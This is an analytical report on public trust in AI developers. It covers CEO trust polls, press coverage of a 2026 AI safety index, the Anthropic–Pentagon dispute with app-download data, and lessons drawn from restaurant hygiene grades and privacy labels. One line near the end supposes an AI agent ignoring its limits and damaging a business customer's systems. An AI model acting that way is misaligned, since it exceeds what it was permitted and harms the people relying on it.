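| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | −3 | 65% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | −33 | 75% or 76% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | −51 | 69% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | −66 | 71% |

Nadella does best in both polls, but Amodei is well ahead of Altman and Zuckerberg in one and behind them in the other. This may be because young adults see Amodei differently, and because disliking someone is not quite the same as doubting that he will act responsibly on AI. The answer options may also matter. For Nadella, the "trust" and "don't trust" answers total 100%, which suggests that people who didn't know a leader still had to choose.

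A poll that offers only "trust" and "don't trust" can make a lesser-known leader look especially untrustworthy, because people who don't know him may choose "don't trust". Suppose 15% of people like leader X, 25% dislike him and 60% don't know him, while 30% like leader Y, 60% dislike him and 10% don't know him. X's net rating of −10 is better than Y's −30. But if everyone who doesn't know a leader chooses "don't trust", distrust is 85% for X and 70% for Y, even though no one has changed their mind.

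Many surveys ask only about AI companies as a group. Anthropic found that 15% of Americans trusted these companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution it asked about, compared with 43% for independent experts. An AI developer has little to gain from publishing that result, so sponsor bias seems unlikely here. But Anthropic reported no results for individual companies. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from 13 November, also asked people to rate the leaders of all major AI companies together.

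British polling has the same limitation. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reported that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 50% for Big Tech. Respondents distinguished between the two groups, although Google and Microsoft belong to both. Daily AI users were the only group in which favourable views (41%) outnumbered unfavourable ones (34%). How often people use AI may therefore affect their opinion of any developer, regardless of its safety record.

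### Knowing what a company has promised

None of these surveys tests whether people know a company's safety policy. Someone could know of Anthropic from the Pentagon dispute and admire its refusal without knowing that its promise to delay dangerous models depends on what its competitors do.

In June 2026 the US government was blocking Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Mythos model, on national security grounds. During the block, Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. If most adults didn't know enough about a dispute in that month's news to have an opinion, very few are likely to know the conditions in a 21-page safety policy.

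Verasight's own article on the survey, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), emphasizes that twice as many people trusted the government as trusted Anthropic. Its text doesn't mention the 56%, so a reader would probably think the public had chosen a side.

The same survey found that 89% supported requiring AI companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems. California already required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they released new models. Verasight didn't ask whether respondents knew about this requirement or had looked at any of the summaries.

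People were also sceptical of companies' motives. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed, 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% thought both equally and 33% weren't sure. The question named no company or bill, so someone who knew that Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 and OpenAI had disputed it couldn't have expressed that in the answer.

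A pollster could test knowledge of safety policies fairly cheaply. One question might describe four versions of a promise to delay a dangerous model and ask which one Anthropic has made. Some people would guess correctly, so the pollster would have to correct for luck. If people who don't know choose at random among m options:

share who know = (share correct − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With four options, 40% correct would mean that about 20% knew the answer, because (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. The pollster could also include an invented policy, as Caltech included an invented company, to see how many people claim to recognise it.

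### How the press reported the July index

Few people will read the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, so its effect on the public depends largely on news coverage. The institute released the summer edition on 7 July 2026. Comparing some of the stories with the index shows that they reported most of the grades correctly but did not convey everything the grades meant.

Axios reported the grades and the changes in rank correctly, explained the method and described the institute's history of campaigning. It also obtained a reply from Mistral, which came last and had not answered the institute's survey. Mistral argued that the index penalised open models, because businesses that use them can build in their own safety controls. It also saw a risk in letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

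The South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun also reported the grades and rankings correctly. eWEEK printed the top three companies' numerical scores, which most other stories left out.

AFP swapped DeepSeek and Z.ai when it reported the Future of Life Institute's rankings. Its story, as NDTV published it, put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the institute's table has Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. An attentive reader could have noticed the error without opening the index, because the same story had earlier placed xAI seventh, "just ahead of" DeepSeek and Mistral.

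Errors in agency stories can spread quickly. NDTV says its staff edited only the headline, and Digital Journal also carried AFP's report, under the title *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). The mistake would matter most to someone comparing Chinese developers, since it places the weakest of the three above the other two.

AFP also wrote that all nine companies were failing to combat existential threats. Six of them got an F for existential safety, but the top three got a D or D+. The reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate", so AFP's wording is defensible as a summary of their opinion, but it leaves out the only differences between the companies' grades in that domain.

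Some coverage hardly used the ranking. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) was an audio segment with 83 words of accompanying text. Its headline and summary were about companies retreating from their promises. That was arguably the more important finding, but it applied to four companies and so gave listeners little help in telling them apart. The summary also said the companies had backed away "quietly". This is unfair to Anthropic at least, which explained its change of approach in the introduction to its new policy.

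A ranking can also turn into praise that the graders never gave. The headline of a journalist's newsletter, *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), puts "safest" in quotation marks, but the first sentence omits them and calls Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. The experts had graded nine companies, chosen mainly for the popularity of their models, and gave the best of them a C+. Krishan was using the contrast to draw attention to the reviewers' criticism of Anthropic's military work, but a reader could still think the experts had declared the company safe.

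Headlines about polls can also mislead by singling out one company. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) described the CNBC poll, in which a majority distrusted each of the nine leaders. More respondents distrusted Palantir's Alex Karp (81%) and Peter Thiel (79%) than Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and about as many distrusted Google's Sundar Pichai. The article compares Amodei only with Altman and Zuckerberg, who did slightly better.

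The index comes out twice a year, which also causes confusion. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the winter edition in Fortune on 5 December 2025, but a graphic republished in January 2026 appears to have used an older edition. Readers can catch some such mistakes by checking OpenAI's grade, which was a C+ in the winter edition. A graphic from that January with any other grade for OpenAI was out of date.

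The headline of Kulp's article calls the whole ranking "an existential safety index" and puts Meta, DeepSeek and xAI close to the bottom of the grading scale. Existential safety is only one of the index's six domains, and all three companies had an overall D that winter. Someone who saw only the headline could easily have taken a grade in one domain as the company's overall grade.

These stories aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often journalists get developers' safety claims wrong. That would take a content analysis, in which researchers collect a large set of stories, have at least two people code each one, and compare every claim with the original document. It would be especially useful to measure how often reporters repeat a company's description of its own policy without checking the text, because a missing condition in a promise is harder to spot than an error in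 a ranking.

### What a letter grade keeps and loses

A letter grade fits in a headline and conveys more than a rank. Anthropic's first place could mean that it is excellent or only that the others are worse, but its C+ shows that the reviewers were not impressed. The grades also show the large gap between the top three developers and the rest, which ranks would hide.

But two developers with the same letter grade can be almost a full step apart on the scale. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, although OpenAI narrowly missed a C+ and Google DeepMind was only 0.01 above the bottom of the C range. xAI (0.65) and Mistral (0.33) both failed, although xAI scored about twice as high as Mistral and was 0.05 short of a D-.

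Small changes in score can also look like important news. Eight of the nine developers had been graded the previous winter. Since then, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen, Meta's had risen, and the other three were unchanged. Axios and AFP both reported the changes in rank for Meta and xAI, but neither mentioned that OpenAI had gone from a C+ to a C. OpenAI's score was so close to the boundary between the two grades that the omission probably misled fewer readers than a headline about its fall would have.

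The overall grade also leaves out the reasons behind it. Anthropic's C+ averages a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, among other grades. That average is of little use to a journalist who wants to know whether the company discloses enough, or to a voter who worries about losing control of AI. The Future of Life Institute's recommendations for each company are more specific. It wants Anthropic to restore its earlier pause commitment and OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. A news story could state either recommendation in one sentence, and readers would learn more from it about how the two companies differ than from a C+ and a C.

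## Does a clear position draw public attention?

Few people read safety policies or scorecards, but in the last week of February 2026 many Americans reacted within days to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company's Claude app rose to first place on Apple's US chart of free apps. In the same week Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause development, which bears more directly on catastrophic risk, and there is little sign that the public noticed. The refusal was a clear position and the change to the promise was more complicated, but that difference may have had little to do with the public's reaction, because so much else happened that month.

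### The dispute day by day

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted Anthropic to make its models available for "all lawful purposes". He threatened to end the company's contract and label it a national security risk if it refused, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The table combines that account with the date of Anthropic's policy announcement and two later reports, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) and *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

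| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 February | Anthropic runs its first Super Bowl advertisement, which mocks OpenAI for putting advertising in ChatGPT |
| 24 February | Anthropic releases version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which its promises to delay depend on competitors |
| By 27 February | Amodei rejects the Pentagon's terms |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months; Hegseth says he is designating the company a supply-chain risk; hours later, OpenAI announces its own Pentagon deal |
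| 28 February | The United States strikes Iran; Claude reaches first place on Apple's chart |
| 2 March | Altman says OpenAI shouldn't have rushed its deal, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy" |
| 5 March | The Pentagon formally confirms the designation, which could force military contractors to stop using Claude |
| August | A federal judge strikes down the designation |
| 3 September | A Pentagon official says Anthropic is still a supply-chain risk; the company is fighting a second designation, under a different law, in an appeals court |

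### What the app data show

Claude ranked 131st on Apple's chart on 30 January, according to Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off*, and first on 28 February. It made most of that climb before the government acted. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at 42nd just before the Super Bowl advertisements, and Al Manassa puts it at sixth on 25 February, two days before Trump's order. It then had only five of the 130 places left to climb, though the last few are the hardest because the leading apps have so many downloads.

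The most detailed daily figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the following changes from one day to the next.

| US measure | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | Not given |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
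| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| ChatGPT daily users | Not given | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT uninstalls | Not given | +295% | Not given |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | Not given | +775% | +100% |

Other companies' estimates are hard to combine with these. In *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*, Ariel (2026) used Appfigures data to put Claude's downloads at about 63,000 a day in mid-January and 225,000 on 17 February. Similarweb figures published by Digiday put US downloads at 185,510 on 1 March, up 69% from about 110,000 the day before. The Appfigures numbers seem to be worldwide, since Ariel credits ChatGPT with 56 million downloads in January, close to the 53 million worldwide that Appfigures reports for that month in *AI Took Three of the Top Ten App Download Spots in April*. The lower Similarweb figures therefore may not mean that downloads fell during the dispute.

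The estimates also conflict for the same day and country. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's US downloads fell by 5% on 1 March, while Similarweb estimates that they rose by almost 4%.

Claude reached first place on Apple's chart, but Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from another app-data company, shows ChatGPT still ahead in total US downloads on 28 February and 1 March. On 2 March, Claude was only fifth on Google's app store, although by Sensor Tower's count it overtook ChatGPT in US downloads that day.

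### Large percentages and small numbers

A 295% rise means that uninstalls nearly quadrupled, but Lee doesn't give the number they rose from, so the people who uninstalled could still be a small share of users. If an app has 50 million users and 20,000 of them delete it on an ordinary day, a 295% rise would bring that to 79,000, or about 0.16% of users.

For the one-star reviews, a reader can work out the numbers. Lee reports that ChatGPT received just over 5,000 on Monday 2 March, up 480% in a day. Working backwards through the daily changes gives:

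Sunday: 5,000 / 5.80 ≈ 860

Saturday: 860 / 2.00 ≈ 430

Friday: 430 / 8.75 ≈ 50

The 775% surge, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation* also reported, was therefore a rise from about 50 reviews to about 430. Monday's 480% increase was smaller in percentage terms but added more than 4,000 reviews.

Comparing growth rates for a large app and a small one can be even more misleading. On 2 March, during a boycott of ChatGPT, Claude's daily users worldwide grew by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%. Lee notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If Claude had one million daily users, it would have gained 100,000, while ChatGPT, with 60 million, would have gained 1.8 million, 18 times as many.

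A Saturday fall in ChatGPT's use may also be partly routine, because fewer people work or study at weekends. According to Lee, the app had only 2% fewer daily US users than in the previous week. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults, starting on 3 March, and found that 31% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 3% had used Claude.

### Attention, approval and switching

A download shows that someone is curious about an app, not that they approve of the company or will stop using a competitor's product. Claude's US downloads roughly doubled over 27 and 28 February (1.37 × 1.51 ≈ 2.07), while its daily users grew by about 27% over three days. Some newcomers also paid for subscriptions. Lee reports that in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% and then 25% on the same two days, or 60% in total.

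Digiday published scores from Pulsar, a company that analyses online conversation, for how positively people were discussing each developer. After the refusal and OpenAI's deal, Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. Anthropic apparently gained less goodwill than OpenAI lost. The scores cover people who post about AI companies, who probably care more about the subject than most of the public.

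The visible protest was small compared with ChatGPT's audience. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that a Reddit post calling on people to delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes and that a boycott account on Instagram gained about 10,000 followers. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time.

Evidence on switching is mixed. In its June brief, Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. The share of ChatGPT users who also used Claude rose from 1.4% in January to 3.7% in May, and the share of Claude users who also used ChatGPT was rising too, from 58.3% in January. But these figures don't fit Apptopia's estimates of each app's size. If Claude had about 17% of daily users and ChatGPT about 38%, 3.7% of ChatGPT's users would be only about 8% of Claude's. Apptopia may count users differently in the two calculations,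 so its conclusion is somewhat uncertain.

None of these measures tracks support for regulation, because someone who deleted ChatGPT in protest at the war in Iran might not want any new AI law.

### Attention to the weaker pause promise

Journalists covered Anthropic's policy revision. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and TIME interviewed one of its executives about the reasons. But nobody seems to have published figures for searches, news stories or social-media posts about the revision that are comparable to those for the Pentagon dispute. Pulsar's tracking ran from 20 February to 4 March, so it covered both events, but the published scores only compare the periods before and after OpenAI's deal.

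Digiday concluded that the public was responding "to the fight it can see", not the fine print. That is plausible, and the app data offer some support. By Lee's figures, Claude ranked more than 20 places below the top of Apple's chart on 22 February and sixth the day after the revision came out. If the news put anyone off, there were too few of them to stop the app's climb.

Even so, an app chart is a poor way to compare public attention to the two events. Someone who admired the refusal could download Claude in a few seconds, but someone who disliked the weaker promise might do nothing visible if they had never used Claude. Comparing searches for each story over the same days would be fairer. Google Trends allows this, but it scales results to the most popular search in the comparison, so the policy revision might show as zero next to the dispute even if thousands of people had looked it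 up. Counting the news stories that mention each event would avoid this problem.

### Other explanations for the surge

Claude's popularity was rising before the dispute became national news. Ariel, writing a week before the government punished Anthropic, attributed the rise to the Super Bowl advertisement. Claude's downloads in the week of the game were 211% higher than in mid-January, while ChatGPT's fell by 2%, Gemini's by 12% and Grok's by 15%. Fast Company (2026) also suggested that the advertisement helped start the later surge.

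The effect looks smaller in other data. EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%* reports an 11% rise in daily users, from BNP Paribas figures, and a 6.5% rise in site visits. Downloads also peaked nine days after the game, which Ariel attributes to word of mouth and press coverage. The ad took a clear position that Claude would carry no advertising, so it may be another case of clarity drawing attention, though on a subject unrelated to catastrophic risk.

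In March, Apptopia instead attributed Claude's success mainly to product improvements and campaigns to get people to install the app. The share of users who stopped using Claude had fallen from 55% in August to 36% in February. But Apptopia didn't publish how many installs came from the campaigns, and it conceded that growth sped up as the dispute became public. A gradual improvement since August also doesn't explain why downloads doubled in two days.

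The government's retaliation probably contributed a lot, since a president's attack on a company by name draws more publicity than a safety policy would. Claude's downloads rose 37% on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's deal came only hours after the punishment, so most of that day's downloads probably had little to do with OpenAI. But Amodei's refusal was also public by then, and daily figures can't separate its effect from that of the government's reaction. ChatGPT's downloads also rose 14% that day, which suggests that some of the interest was in AI generally.

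The conflict with OpenAI came next. People who objected to OpenAI's deal had an obvious alternative in Claude, and some posted guides to switching from ChatGPT. The rise in ChatGPT uninstalls on 28 February is hard to explain without the deal, because Anthropic's refusal alone gave nobody a reason to delete it.

The subject of the dispute also helped it draw attention. Many people already had opinions about government surveillance and machines that kill, so they could react without learning anything about AI. Few had an opinion on whether a company should pause once its models can replace its researchers, so the revised pause promise might have attracted less interest even if Anthropic had written it in one clear sentence.

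OpenAI's experience is the best evidence that the wording of a position did not draw the attention. Altman argued that OpenAI's deal had the same core limits that Anthropic had demanded, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. If people had responded only to the stated limits, OpenAI should have benefited too. Instead, people praised Anthropic, which had lost a contract over its limits, and criticised OpenAI, which had gained it. Anyone could understand the loss of a contract worth up to $200 million as a sign of commitment. But Fast Company described OpenAI's contract as less prohibitive and less legally binding, and OpenAI later amended it, so its position may also have been less clear.

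### How to test whether clarity mattered

Subtracting the growth of an app that had no part in the dispute is a simple improvement on the published figures. Claude's US downloads rose by about 107% over 27 and 28 February, and Gemini's by 9%. The difference, 98 percentage points, is a rough estimate of growth specific to Claude. It excludes a general rise in interest in AI apps, but does not separate the effects of the refusal, the retaliation, the quarrel with OpenAI and any install campaign.

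Hourly data would help, because a few hours separated Trump's order from OpenAI's announcement. Interviews with new users would help more. Before mentioning the Pentagon, a pollster could ask a random sample of people who installed Claude that week where they had heard of it and what they knew about the dispute.

One case can't separate explanations that all applied at once, however detailed the data. Researchers would need dozens of developers' public positions, including clear ones that nobody attacked and vague ones that caused controversy. Coders who didn't know how much attention each statement had received could rate how clear it was, how much the company stood to lose by it, how familiar the subject was and whether it had an opponent. Researchers could then use search data and news coverage to check whether clear statements drew more attention than vague ones on similar subjects. They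 would have to include statements that drew almost no attention, because almost any feature shared by a collection of famous cases would look effective.

### Whether the effect lasted

Claude's growth continued well after the dispute was no longer front-page news. Apptopia estimated Claude's share of daily US users among seven chatbot apps at 1.5% in January and nearly 4% in February. The share was 10% in March according to Apptopia's April brief, 13.1% in April according to the May brief, and about 17% by the June brief.

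Surveys show a smaller increase. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Ipsos asked random samples of American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. The share naming Claude was 3.0% on 3–5 March, 4.4% on 13–15 March and 4.3% on 3–5 April. Only 50 to 90 people in each sample used Claude, so the estimates are imprecise. The upward trend was barely significant at the conventional 5% level (p = 0.045), and would not have been if Epoch AI had corrected for testing ten services at once. Epoch AI also warns that the survey can't show whether any particular event caused the increase.

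The survey also started too late, because its first sample came after Claude had reached the top of Apple's chart. Epoch AI was still running it in October 2026, but the case lacks the baseline that a January start would have provided. Edison Research did survey weekly use of Claude in February, and PPC Land reports that it rose from 4% that month to 9% in May.

By September, growth had slowed across the market. Apptopia then ranked Meta AI second in the United States with 17.7% of daily users, so Claude had a smaller share. Apptopia's spring comparison didn't include Meta AI, so the shares from the two periods aren't directly comparable. The American Bazaar reported Sensor Tower estimates of 245 million monthly users worldwide for Claude and over 1.1 billion for ChatGPT.

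Claude therefore kept many more users than it had before the dispute, but the dispute may not be why they stayed. Anthropic released new models during the year and had another public fight with the government over export controls. People who first installed Claude in protest may have stayed because they liked using it. None of these figures shows whether those users still remembered the surveillance and weapons limits by the autumn, or had ever heard of the company's safety framework.

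### Open letters and calls for a slowdown

The best-known early attempts to draw public attention to AI risk were two statements from 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it.

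The March letter was much more specific than the May statement. It named an action, a minimum length and a threshold, though no leading laboratory carried out the six-month pause. The May statement committed its signatories to nothing, but it also made news around the world, largely because of who had signed it. We can't learn much from either about the value of a clear company position, because signatories from competing companies all endorsed the same words. The number of signatures also doesn't show how many members of the public heard about either one.

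More recent polling does measure public attention to calls for a slowdown. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026, about a week after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, more oversight and stronger safety standards.

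For a subject this technical, 69% is high. It may be too high, because people often claim to have followed news they only half remember, and the question combined several proposals. The pollsters could have estimated how many people overclaim by asking about an invented news story, as Alvarez and colleagues did with an invented company. The question also covered the companies as a group, so the 69% includes people who couldn't say which chief executive had proposed what.

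If most of the public did follow these vague calls, several famous executives can draw attention without a clear position when they say something surprising in the same week, soon after the Hugging Face attack.

In the same poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. These figures don't show whether the people who had followed the news were the ones who approved. Since 69% had followed it and 55% approved, anywhere from 24% (69 + 55 − 100) to 55% of respondents could have done both. The published results don't compare people who had followed the news with people who hadn't, and no identical question was asked before the calls began.

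An older poll suggests that much of this support already existed. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it. The polls used different questions, so opposition may not really have fallen from 25% to 13%.

Reuters and Ipsos found that 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and that most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. A developer's call for a slowdown can therefore win support for regulation without improving the developer's reputation. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Each poll had a margin of error of about three points, so the margin for the difference is about 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)), and the three-point rise could be due to chance.

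### Experiments on safety messages

No published survey experiment seems to have varied how specific or credible a developer's safety statement is and measured the effect on the public. Slingshot Strategies came close when it described the Pentagon dispute and asked for reactions, but everyone received much the same description, so the results can't show which detail caused the praise for Anthropic.

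Research on politicians suggests clarity may not always help. In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009), Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling showed voters hypothetical candidates with either precise or vague positions. Vagueness generally didn't repel voters and sometimes attracted them, especially to candidates from their own party. Voters could assume a vague candidate agreed with them. A developer that promises only "appropriate" safeguards might benefit in the same way among people who already like its products.

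A similar experiment about AI developers could give each participant one of four statements from an invented company. The statement would promise either "appropriate testing" or 20 days of outside testing before release, and would say either that the company checks itself or that an independent auditor publishes the results. Participants would then say separately whether they would read more about the company, trust it, switch products, or support a law requiring such tests.

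The sample would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many people in each group:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people who would give the answer anyway. If about half would trust the company and the researchers want to detect a difference of five percentage points, n is 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05², or 1,600. Half of all participants would see the specific promise and half the vague one, so 3,200 people would be enough to test the effect of specificity. The same 3,200 could be used to test the effect of the auditor. Testing whether the auditor matters more when the promise is specific would take about four times as many people, assuming an effect of the same size.

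Such an experiment could show whether clear promises win trust once people read them, but not whether people would come across them, because participants would be paid to read the statement. A field test could measure that by sending different versions of a real announcement to randomly chosen groups of a developer's customers and counting how many in each group open it. Anthropic or OpenAI could run one at little cost, though either would have an interest in publishing only a flattering result.

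## Which forms of disclosure help non-experts compare?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a better disclosure format would help the public tell AI developers apart. Researchers have tested formats for restaurants, websites and apps, where companies also know far more than their customers do. The best-known success is the letter grade in restaurant windows, although later research has cast doubt on its most famous result.

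### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county responded within a month by ordering restaurants to display hygiene grades, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results on a standard card.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie combined inspection results from 1996 to 1998 with confidential tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

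People used the 20% figure to argue for grading elsewhere. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found it cited in 61% of the policy debates they identified. But when they extended the hospital data back to 1983, they saw that Southern California had had a large salmonella outbreak and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since about 1994.

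The outbreak matters because of how Jin and Leslie estimated the effect. In simplified form:

effect = (change in Los Angeles) − (change in the rest of California)

This works only if admissions in both places would have followed the same trend without the cards. Suppose an outbreak raises admissions to 5 per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and 4 elsewhere, and both then return to 3. The formula gives −2 − (−1) = −1, so a researcher would credit the cards with preventing one admission per 100,000 people even if the cards did nothing. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, and found nearly identical apparent effects.

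Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline was still clear compared with central and northern California. They conceded that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why admissions began to fall years before the rule.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still good evidence that customers responded to the grades. It is less certain that kitchens became cleaner, because Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out more generous marking by inspectors, and that check is now in doubt.

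Safety grades for AI developers would be even harder to check against real harm than restaurant grades. Ho and colleagues had planned to track hospital admissions for food poisoning in a trial of restaurant grading in Seattle, but the numbers fluctuated so much that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect. AI catastrophes are much rarer than food poisoning, so a grader has to measure something more frequent, such as how often attacks get past a model's filters, and argue that it predicts serious harm.

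### Long policies and short labels

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Seventy-four per cent skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that takes about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, and 98% missed clauses that let NameDrop share their data with employers and the National Security Agency, and take their first-born child as payment.

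A person reading 250 to 280 words a minute, the speed the researchers assumed, can read about 300 to 340 words in 73 seconds. A safety disclosure for the general public therefore has to be shorter than a page.

Shortening a document can also make it more misleading. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* tested several formats on 749 people, who could not reliably understand companies' practices from any of them. With layered notices, which put a summary in front of the full policy, people answered questions faster but less accurately. They may have relied on the summary even when the answer was only in the full text.

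Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues had more success in *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), a study of 764 people. They compared a table modelled on food labels and two shorter standard formats with full and layered privacy policies. People generally found information faster and more accurately in the standard formats. With a standard table, a reader who has learned where to find information about one company can look in the same place for the next, and a blank row is easy to notice.

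Apple has required privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020, but developers fill them in themselves. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) found that 22.2% of the apps it studied claimed to collect no data. Of those, 68.6%, or about 15% of all the apps studied, contacted a known tracking domain the first time someone opened them. Some developers may have made honest mistakes, because they often don't know everything that other companies' tracking software collects.

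App developers also have a commercial reason to leave data collection off their privacy labels. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research showing that demand for an app falls when its label discloses sensitive data collection. *Lalaine* (2022), a study of 5,102 iPhone apps, warns that false labels can trick privacy-conscious consumers into downloading apps that collect a lot of their data. Researchers can catch a false privacy label by monitoring what an app sends, but a false claim about how an AI developer decides whether to release a model is harder to catch because they can't observe the decision.

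### Seeing the information in time

Customers are more likely to use information they see while choosing. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. They fell by a further 9% when Yelp added an alert to the pages of restaurants with poor scores. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

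The equivalent place for an AI developer's safety label would be an app store page or the form a company uses to compare suppliers. Even there, a label would probably influence ordinary users less than a hygiene grade influences diners, who protect themselves by avoiding a dirty restaurant. Avoiding a careless AI developer leaves people just as exposed to an attack made with its model. Business buyers have more reason to care, since an AI agent that ignores its limits could damage their own systems.

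### What people make of silence

Economic theory gives a reason to think labels need not be compulsory. Suppose a seller's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, and the seller can reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A seller with a 5 will reveal it. Buyers can then infer that silence means 4 or less, so a seller with a 4 does better by revealing it too. The same reasoning applies to 3 and then to 2, until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by disclosing.

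In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people treat silence as a bad sign. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to another player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. Players revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Guessers were not suspicious enough when a number was hidden, so their guesses were too high on average, unless they received repeated feedback on their mistakes.

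Customers of AI developers rarely get feedback on whether their assumptions about safeguards are right. Someone who wrongly assumes that a developer with no safety framework has good private safeguards may not find out for years. A developer with poor safeguards can therefore gain by publishing nothing.

The restaurant study is more encouraging. In some cities within Los Angeles County, restaurants received a grade card but could choose whether to display it. Hygiene scores there improved almost as much as in cities where display was compulsory. Jin and Leslie caution that those restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon. Diners could also tell that a card existed and wonder why it wasn't in the window, but few people know that an AI developer might have a safety framework. If a standard comparison printed "none published" beside a developer's name, readers would see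 that the framework was missing.

### How a simple grade goes wrong

A grade is useful only if it consistently separates good performers from bad ones. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure systems, cites Daniel Ho's findings of restaurant grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Diners can't use the grade to choose if nearly every restaurant has an A, and they may choose wrongly if the grade depends on the inspector.

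Companies can also improve their grades without improving what the grades are meant to measure. Ho and colleagues cite research concluding that report cards on heart surgery did more harm than good because of how hospitals selected patients. Leslie similarly thought that graded health insurers might change their behaviour to suit the criteria, even if the criteria were wrong for them (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

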